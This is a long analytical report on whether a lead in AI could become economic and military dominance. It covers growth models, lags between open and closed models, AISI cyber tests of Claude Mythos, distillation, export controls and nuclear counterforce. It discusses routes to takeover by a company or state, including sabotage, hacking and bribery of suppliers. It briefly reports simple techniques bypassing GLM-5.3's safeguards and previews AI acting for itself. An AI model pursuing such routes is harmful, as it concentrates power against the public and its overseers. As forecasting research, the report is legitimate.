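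Davidson also considers whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people control equal shares of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49, then 26 of the winners might then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson answers that some groups take such risks anyway, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help members make binding promises not to split. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

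Overall, he thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

### From software to technology to industry

How much time followers have depends on the order in which different kinds of progress speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three overlapping stages.

An intelligence explosion comes first, mainly in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that shortages of computing power or data could slow the feedback loop. But the loop could still move quickly, because better software can run on existing chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

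A technology explosion follows as AI researchers turn to other fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a 1,000-fold rise in research effort over ten years would produce a century's worth of progress in that decade. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Once AI matches human researchers, they expect AI research capacity to grow at least ten-billion-fold in ten years, even if computing power stops growing. That would far exceed the required increase, but the projection relies on recent trends in AI efficiency continuing for a decade.

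In the industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides this into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human labor, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. Estimates of how fast industry could double vary widely.

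| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories that take two years to build, with three-quarters of them building more factories | 2.5 years |
| Records of what each industry buys from the others, with labour assumed free | About 1 year |
| A $100,000 robot that does the work of five people, with all its earnings spent on more robots | Under 6 months |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | Under a week |

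The one-year figure comes from an interview with the researcher Damon Binder, summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, and the others come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Fruit flies show that a complex machine with a brain and limbs can reproduce in days, but not that people or AIs could design a robot factory that does the same. A factory would also need planning permission.

The country that leads in software might not lead in industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an authoritarian state could reinvest more of its output and ignore environmental rules. Forethought's researchers consider the possibility that such a state would lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race.

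### Would secrets still leak?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how quickly technology would spread to rivals. He repeated his argument that leaks and spying would not speed up much, and said the same of reverse engineering. If China progressed 100 times as fast as normal and American engineers still needed months to reverse-engineer a Chinese product, their copy would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson answered that a faster economy would also ship and adopt products faster, and that copiers start with more clues than inventors do. He saw no reason why AI that speeds up invention 100-fold should speed up copying any less.

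Davidson assumed that the followers also had good AI, whereas Kokotajlo assumed that for some months only the leader did. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if Germany, France and Brazil each had an equally capable AI workforce.

Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a team of AIs in a data centre. He thought it would be much easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but guessed that these account for only a small part of diffusion. He guessed that companies give away more through what they sell and publish, which would not stop just because AIs replaced human researchers.

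The outcome therefore depends heavily on how far behind the followers' AI is. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. He conceded that Germany might be too slow to catch up if it relied on Chinese AI six months behind the American frontier. But if several American companies had equally good AI, competition might lead one of them to sell it to Germany. If only one company had it, that company would have a strong incentive to refuse, since selling would help customers copy its inventions.

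Software progress will slow at some point, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. Davidson thought followers might still catch up if industry had many years of rapid growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He argued that the leader would already own more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth by the time followers had equally good AI. He thought even Israel might gain that share with a six-month lead. He withdrew one version of this example, in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

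Much of this dispute depends on how fast industry can double near the end of the software explosion. If the United States starts with a quarter of world output and everyone else stands still for six months, doubling its output every year lifts its share to only 32%. Doubling every three months lifts it to 57%, enough to pass Davidson's threshold. A country with 0.5% of world output would have to double its output about every 24 days to reach half of the world total in the same period. Davidson said it was hard to know whether doubling times under three months would be possible so soon. Kokotajlo was more confident of rapid industrial growth, but called his best guess about its speed extremely uncertain.

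### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. To get one, it might automate its research before its rivals do and then buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage other projects. Since AI would by then be doing far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work.

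The company would still need factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion by the end, more than everyone else has.

Davidson originally doubted that capital could double every month. He estimated that it would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that pace the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. A reader then asked why he had used the pace just after AGI, since the company's AI would keep improving. Davidson revised his view and decided that the relevant pace is the one at the end of the software explosion, when the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to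 experiment with robots.

This revision made the takeover more plausible to him, though he still didn't expect it to happen. In the scenarios he found most plausible, a company had a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time of about a month that kept getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of what everyone else has. To overtake everyone else in that time, it would have to double every 17 days on average.

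A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could refuse any sale that helped others copy its technology. But it would need help from existing companies, which might demand much of the profit. ASML, for example, could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the AI company could buy ASML, hack it, bribe its employees or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important data on machines not connected to the internet and in its employees' heads, so working around ASML would take many months. If he is right, that delay could use up most of the AI company's lead.

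### Why many economists expect slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. One reason is the Baumol effect, in which the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve limit the growth of the whole. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy often shrinks. American farming is vastly more productive than in 1900, yet it makes up less than 1% of national output, so further gains in farming barely affect total growth. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Philippe Aghion and other economists have shown that even a nearly fully automated economy can grow slowly if a few essential tasks are hard to improve.

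The size of the effect depends on how easily one input can replace another. MacAskill and Moorhouse first assume that research needs only thinking and that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Making technology progress ten times as fast then takes about 21 times as much thinking. If physical work and equipment account for 30% of research and their supply stays fixed, it takes about 80 times as much. This bottleneck is mild compared with the growth they expect in AI research capacity.

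In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher version, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do because some experiments have to follow one another. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, ten million times as many researchers raise it only from 1.5% to about 20% a year. That is still a 13-fold increase, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They admit that their case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

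Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for accelerating growth. They write output as

*Y* = *AK*^*β*

where *A* is technology and *K* is capital, including the AIs and robots that replace workers. The exponent *β* measures how much output rises when capital grows. Growth accelerates if *β* plus a measure of the returns to research is greater than 1. They take 0.32 as the best estimate of those returns for the United States, so *β* has to be above 0.68. If doubling all the machines doubles output, *β* is 1 and the condition holds easily. But scarce land or energy could push *β* down, because those inputs do not double when the number of machines does.

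The same condition determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. If the sum is above 1, larger economies grow faster and the leader pulls away. If it is exactly 1, relative sizes stay the same. If it is below 1, larger economies grow more slowly and the others gain on the leader. Strong bottlenecks would therefore shrink the leader's relative advantage rather than only delay its dominance.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think many objections to explosive growth are weak because they come without an estimate of how much a bottleneck would slow growth.

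Growth can also be very fast without accelerating. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and growth then settles at 18% a year. Countries that enter this phase together keep their relative sizes, so an early entrant gains share only until the others enter it too. If the United States grew 18% a year while everyone else grew 2%, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in about seven and a half years.

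### When growth stops accelerating

In 2026, several researchers examined how long an intelligence explosion could keep accelerating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model by Davidson and others in which AIs do research as well as people and keep making their own software more efficient:

*dA*/*dt* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

In this equation, *A* is efficiency, *C* is computing power and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* (a different quantity from Erdil and Besiroglu's) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant computing power, efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time if *λ* is greater than *β*. More chips give an advantage here too. If *λ* is 0.5, a project with four times its rival's computing power and equally good software improves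 its software twice as fast.

Ord objects that the equation treats the feedback as instantaneous, when designing, training and testing each new system takes time, which he calls the generation time. In a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, much like Yudkowsky's chip researchers. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, speed reaches infinity after four years. But if each generation takes at least a month, for example, at most 12 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely.

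He describes a plausible path in which growth starts at its present, human-driven pace, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, settles at a much faster but steady exponential pace, and finally levels off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in real systems usually bend the curve into an S-shape.

A leader's advantage would change across these phases. Ord notes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The gap widens while growth accelerates, but once both systems grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. When the leader levels off, the follower can catch up.

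Capping the growth rate in Davidson's example shows how much the leader gains before acceleration stops. The leader again starts with 60% of world output, and both sides follow the original curve until they reach the cap.

| Maximum growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 years | 70% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 84% |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 92% |
| 60% | 1.2 years | 99% |

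A leader can therefore come to dominate the world economy without near-infinite growth. This fits Davidson's estimate that output would have to double every couple of years. But if bottlenecks held growth to 10% a year, a leader with 60% of world output would raise its share by only ten percentage points.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents models in which a shortage of people, computing power or data breaks the feedback loop. In some, higher output pays for more computing power and data, which can relieve the shortage. A leader therefore has a reason to sell its AI widely, since the revenue could remove its bottlenecks, but those sales would also give its rivals more to copy.

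Another question is whether a rival can make up for weaker AI by running more copies of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. Its alternative separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If some tasks require better AI, not just more of it, a rival with far more chips may be unable to catch up.

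### Resources in space

A leader whose growth levels off could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody else has claimed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country able to collect most of the rest would dominate the world economically without taking anything another country already uses.

It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of the Solar System, because other countries would see what was at stake and might insist on their share. But even a proportional division could turn a brief lead into lasting dominance. Suppose a country briefly produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the Solar System's energy. Once its technology reaches its limits, other countries will eventually have equally good technology, but only the remaining 10% of the energy.

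MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. They argue that Russia is still powerful largely because of that land, despite several political upheavals. The example supports the claim that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it. But Russia never came close to ruling the world, because other powers were expanding at the same time.

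Arriving first may be a bigger advantage in space. Followers would have to lift their equipment out of the Earth's gravity, while an established space industry could build what it needed from asteroids and moons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that a settled star system might be easier to defend than to attack. They want countries to agree on rules early, because others would be more likely to stop a land grab in space if it clearly broke international law.

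The leader would have to build an industry in space before its rivals caught up. In Davidson's example of hyperbolic growth, the leader has more than eight years to do this. A company six months ahead would have very little time, unless its factories were already doubling every few weeks.

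## Leads and copying among AI developers so far

The dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo depends partly on how far behind the followers' AI would be. In this section, the first mover is the company with the most capable AI, or that company's home country. Up to December 2026, followers trailed the first mover by two to ten months on most measures.

### How far behind are open models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is the easiest lead to measure, because both have known release dates and researchers can give them the same tests.

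Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a public closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

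The same delay can correspond to different gaps in capability. Kimi was 31 points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which had 368 points. Ergo was only 14 points behind Kimi, although both gaps were about three months. Closed models had improved faster in the autumn than in the summer, so the same delay left a follower about twice as many points behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, then matched each open model with a closed one that had done about equally well. Barry's *Open-weight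 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a cybersecurity index that combines many such tests.

| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |
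| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can practise on public tests or train on similar material, and a follower that wants to look competitive has a strong motive to do so. AISI's figures may instead overstate the lag, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

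A single release can also change the estimated gap by months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb puts the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in that analysis. A month later the same company released DeepSeek-R1, which Raschka puts only 130 days behind. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024.

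### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The three leading American companies are so close that their order depends on the test. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, and gave Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI's index ranks Astra above Opus 5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a 72% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two.

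Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous best, Astra's 169. That lead is hard to convert into months. Open models were on average eight points behind when they were four months behind, and at that rate five points would equal about two and a half months. But OpenAI needed about eight months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that rate five points would equal about five months. Some of the lead also exists because Fable 5.2 was the newer model.

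A lead of two and a half to five months is shorter than most of the gaps in the nuclear and space races. By Bostrom's reasoning, the leader would go through a takeoff alone only if it ended within a few months.

### The United States and China

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

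China's best model seems to have come closer since then. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Opus 5.5. Raschka's index puts Kimi further behind, level with Fable 5.1, which was about two months old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By either measure, the leading Chinese developer was weeks or a few months behind, and the gap widened again soon afterwards when Fable 5.2 came out.

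The best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so the lag of open models is largely China's lag behind the United States. Publishing the weights does not cause the lag. Being based in the United States is not enough to close it either, since Amazon's open model trails that of Moonshot, a Chinese company, by about three months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release generally, and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

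Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead. The difference suggests that Anthropic led its nearest rival by around four months, but the models' confidence intervals overlap, so the true lead could have been much smaller or larger.

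This lead was in building attacks. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses, which earlier models already did well. Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, but they had up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a code library that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

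AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* relays the results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

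| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | – | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

OpenAI had therefore matched the first version of Mythos Preview on this test almost at once. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated its lead, but Epoch AI says they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early internal version, and that Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. By 23 July, 15 weeks after the announcement, four publicly available closed models had completed the network, and the best of them did so at least as often as the newer Mythos Preview. The four may include Anthropic's own Fable 5, which became public in June, so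 15 weeks is only an upper limit on how long the public lacked a model that could complete the network. The date also does not show when OpenAI or Google caught up.

Open models took longer to catch up, and observers disagreed about when they did. Uren (2026) wrote in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that they had closed the gap with the leading models, but the July test contradicts this. Kimi K3 managed one full takeover, but on average it got only one step further than Opus 4.6. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, whereas the leading models averaged 20.

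Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came next, and Axios reported on it in August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

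Anthropic sells a competing model with stronger safeguards, so it has an interest in describing GLM-5.3 as both powerful and unsafe. Independent results are more modest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it trailed the leading closed models. Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 at the level of models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but probably not as well.

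The clearest match came with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June as the successor to Mythos Preview, and it is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. An open model took about five months to match Mythos 5, and about seven months to reach or pass Mythos Preview.

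Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of the trend. Open models reached its level at about the time the best closed models would have if the earlier trend had continued. By then Anthropic had released more capable models, so the open models had still not caught up with it. The lead gave defenders some months to prepare, and it would have been worth much less if Anthropic had stopped improving its models in April.

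### How techniques reach rivals

Companies copied the transformer from a published paper. An open-weight model gives rivals even more than a paper does, because they can study it and build on it without repeating the training.

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and about five years later it had the highest-scoring public model. Employers can forbid staff to take documents, but it is much harder to stop them from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

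A follower can also learn from a model it can only rent, without seeing the leader's code or parameters. In distillation, it sends the leader's model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable in this way to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot launched K3. If the accusation is correct, a rival may need only weeks to benefit from a new model.

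The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks, since Moonshot may have trained it mostly on answers about other subjects. This is plausible because a follower can copy only what the leader's model outputs, and Anthropic's safeguards block many requests about hacking. But the results would show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply put less work into cybersecurity. Whatever the cause, the weakness did not last, as K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks after only three more months of work.

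Rivals can steal what a company neither sells nor publishes. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A thief who took the parameters of a finished model would avoid the whole cost of training it, but would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one.

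The measured lags cannot show how much each of these channels matters. A follower three months behind may have copied the leader, or it may have reached the same result independently by reading the same papers and buying similar chips. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because a leader can make copying harder by no longer renting out its model, but this would not stop others from having the same idea.

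### Chips, money and export controls

Computing power is much more concentrated than capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The US share is also well over half, which was Davidson's threshold for economic output.

However, several companies share the American chips. If four of them had equal shares, each would have 18% of the world's AI computing power, which is still more than all of China has. One company would need almost 70% of the American total to own half the world's.

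These positions can also change quickly. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60% of all existing computing power is less than a year old, so a company that outbid its rivals for a single year could overtake them in computing power.

Shortages of computing power have already hurt followers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights partly solved this by letting other companies run the model on their own machines, but it didn't give Moonshot more chips for research.

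If chips alone determined capability, China would be more than two years behind, because that is how long it takes to close a seven-fold gap at 2.5-fold growth a year. The measured lag is three to six months. The comparison is rough, because no company uses a whole country's chips to train one model, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. It still suggests that Chinese companies make up for most of the gap in other ways, perhaps by copying, using more efficient methods or concentrating scarce chips on a few projects. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the differences among the best models up to early 2025, so followers may find it harder to compensate in these ways if the leaders' training runs keep growing.

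American export controls are meant to preserve the difference by keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If so, Moonshot got around the controls, as people got around Britain's bans on exporting machinery. But a smuggler has to move thousands of heavy, expensive machines and find power for them, whereas Samuel Slater could take the design of a cotton mill out of Britain by memorizing it.

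Revenue also helps a leader, because it pays for chips and staff. But competition limits how much a leader can charge for abilities that followers have already matched. When AISI ran its tests, a task that cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and one that cost $12.50 with the older Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. A leader can therefore charge a high price mainly for what nobody else can do yet, which gives it a reason to sell its newest model before others catch up.

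A developer that holds a model back loses sales, and restrictions that keep a capability from attackers can also send legitimate customers to a rival. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

### Has AI research by AI widened the lead?

If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best AI should benefit most, and its lead should grow as AI does more of the work. Some sign of this might have appeared by late 2026.

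Mythos Preview was well above the trend for Anthropic's earlier models, which could mean that progress had accelerated. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that the writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos with models from every company and concluded that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, while the industry as a whole had not accelerated. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether this analysis was meaningful.

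Anthropic had more direct evidence about its progress but said it could not substantiate this publicly because the details of the research advance were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. thezvi adds that the evidence covered past progress, so it could not include any help Mythos gave Anthropic's researchers, which would show up only in models released some months later.

Fable 5.2 came out seven months later and scored above the trend since late 2024. Bogaart and colleagues mention that this could be because AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, but they warn that the score is a single data point. A company can also beat a trend because it bought more chips or had a good idea.

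Most open models come from companies with weaker AI and fewer chips than the leading developers, so their models should have fallen further behind if the leaders' research had sped up much more than theirs.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
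| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 2.2–3.4 months (mid-2026) |
| Artificial Analysis progress index (Raschka) | 4.3 months (January 2025) | 2.1 months (November 2026) |

The leaders do not appear to be pulling away from their followers. Three of the four lags shrank and one grew slightly, though the choice of dates matters, since Raschka also puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind in July 2024, before the earlier date in the table. In its December report, AISI judged that the cybersecurity gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

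A moderate effect could exist without showing up in the measures in the table. Suppose AI doubles the speed of the leader's research, while a follower three months behind has slightly weaker AI that makes its research 1.8 times as fast. If neither copies the other, the follower's lag grows from 3 months to about 4.3 months in a year. The measures differ from each other by more than this increase, so they can rule out a lead that is growing explosively but not one that is growing by a third each year.

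On Raschka's index, a three-month lag put followers more points behind in the autumn than in the summer, but two periods are too few to establish a trend.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview roughly as good at cyberattacks as GPT-5.5 before it announced the model, and for two months after the announcement, a measure based on publicly available models would have missed Mythos. The lag that matters for an intelligence explosion is between the models that companies use for their own research, and outsiders can seldom measure it.

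Followers have also had unusually good access to the leaders' work. The leading companies sell most of their best models within months, partly because they need the money, and rivals can then test the models, learn from their outputs and see what is possible. A company would have less reason to sell if it could improve its AI faster by using its chips for research than by renting them to customers. If it stopped selling, its rivals would lose a source of training data, and the public scores used to measure its lead would cover only the models it had already released.

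## Turning a lead into control over states

So far, the leading AI developers have been months ahead of their rivals. Even a much larger lead would not by itself make other states obey. The proposed routes to control are cyberattacks, persuasion, buying influence, a coup at home, and weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Some need years of construction and others almost none, and a route that suits a state may be useless to a company. This section first considers a state as the first mover, then a company, then an AI acting for itself.

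### A generation ahead in weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest case that a lead in AI would bring military dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to advance military technology by decades in a few years. He illustrates the advantage this would give with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

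He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast enough intelligence explosion. For a lead of one to three years to equal one of 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance about 7 to 30 times as fast as usual. For a six-month lead, it would have to advance at least 40 times as fast.

But besides having better designs, the coalition had spent years building the aircraft and training the crews. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a country with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm still has to build factories and production lines and make thousands of small decisions about how its army will use the drones. People disagree about those decisions, and cleverness alone doesn't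 settle the disagreements. A lead in AI therefore becomes a lead in weapons only after a delay, during which a rival's AI may catch up. Robot factories, which Aschenbrenner expects, would shorten the delay, but even he thinks it could take up to a decade for the leader's economy to dwarf the others.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and this matters more than anything else in the comparison.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

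A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to whoever will accept more risk. A country fighting for its existence will accept very high risk. If he is right, better weapons and a far larger economy would not let the leading group take over Russia, China or the United States unless it could destroy nearly all of that country's nuclear forces at once or stop nearly all of its missiles.

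Aschenbrenner thinks it could do both. Better sensors would find submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile left.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes the steps in more detail. The attacker's best chance would be a surprise strike in peacetime, when most missiles, bombers and submarines are at known bases and only a few submarines are hidden at sea. The table lists the attacker's tasks beside the defender's possible responses, drawn from Pimpale, Fearon, and Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025).

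| Attacker's task | Proposed means | Defender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy silos before anyone orders a launch | Missiles from nearby submarines or from orbit that arrive in under 10 minutes, when leaders need at least 15 to respond | Keep forces on higher alert; let more people order a launch |
| Find submarines at sea | Better sensors in space and under water | Send more submarines out; hide some in large lakes |
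| Find mobile launchers | Radar satellites and automated image analysis | Disperse them; use tunnels and decoys |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit | Missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes, bombs hidden in the attacker's country |

The last task is the furthest from present abilities. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at every incoming missile and the shots were independent, it could engage only 11 missiles, fewer than a single submarine can carry, and there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of the 11 got through.

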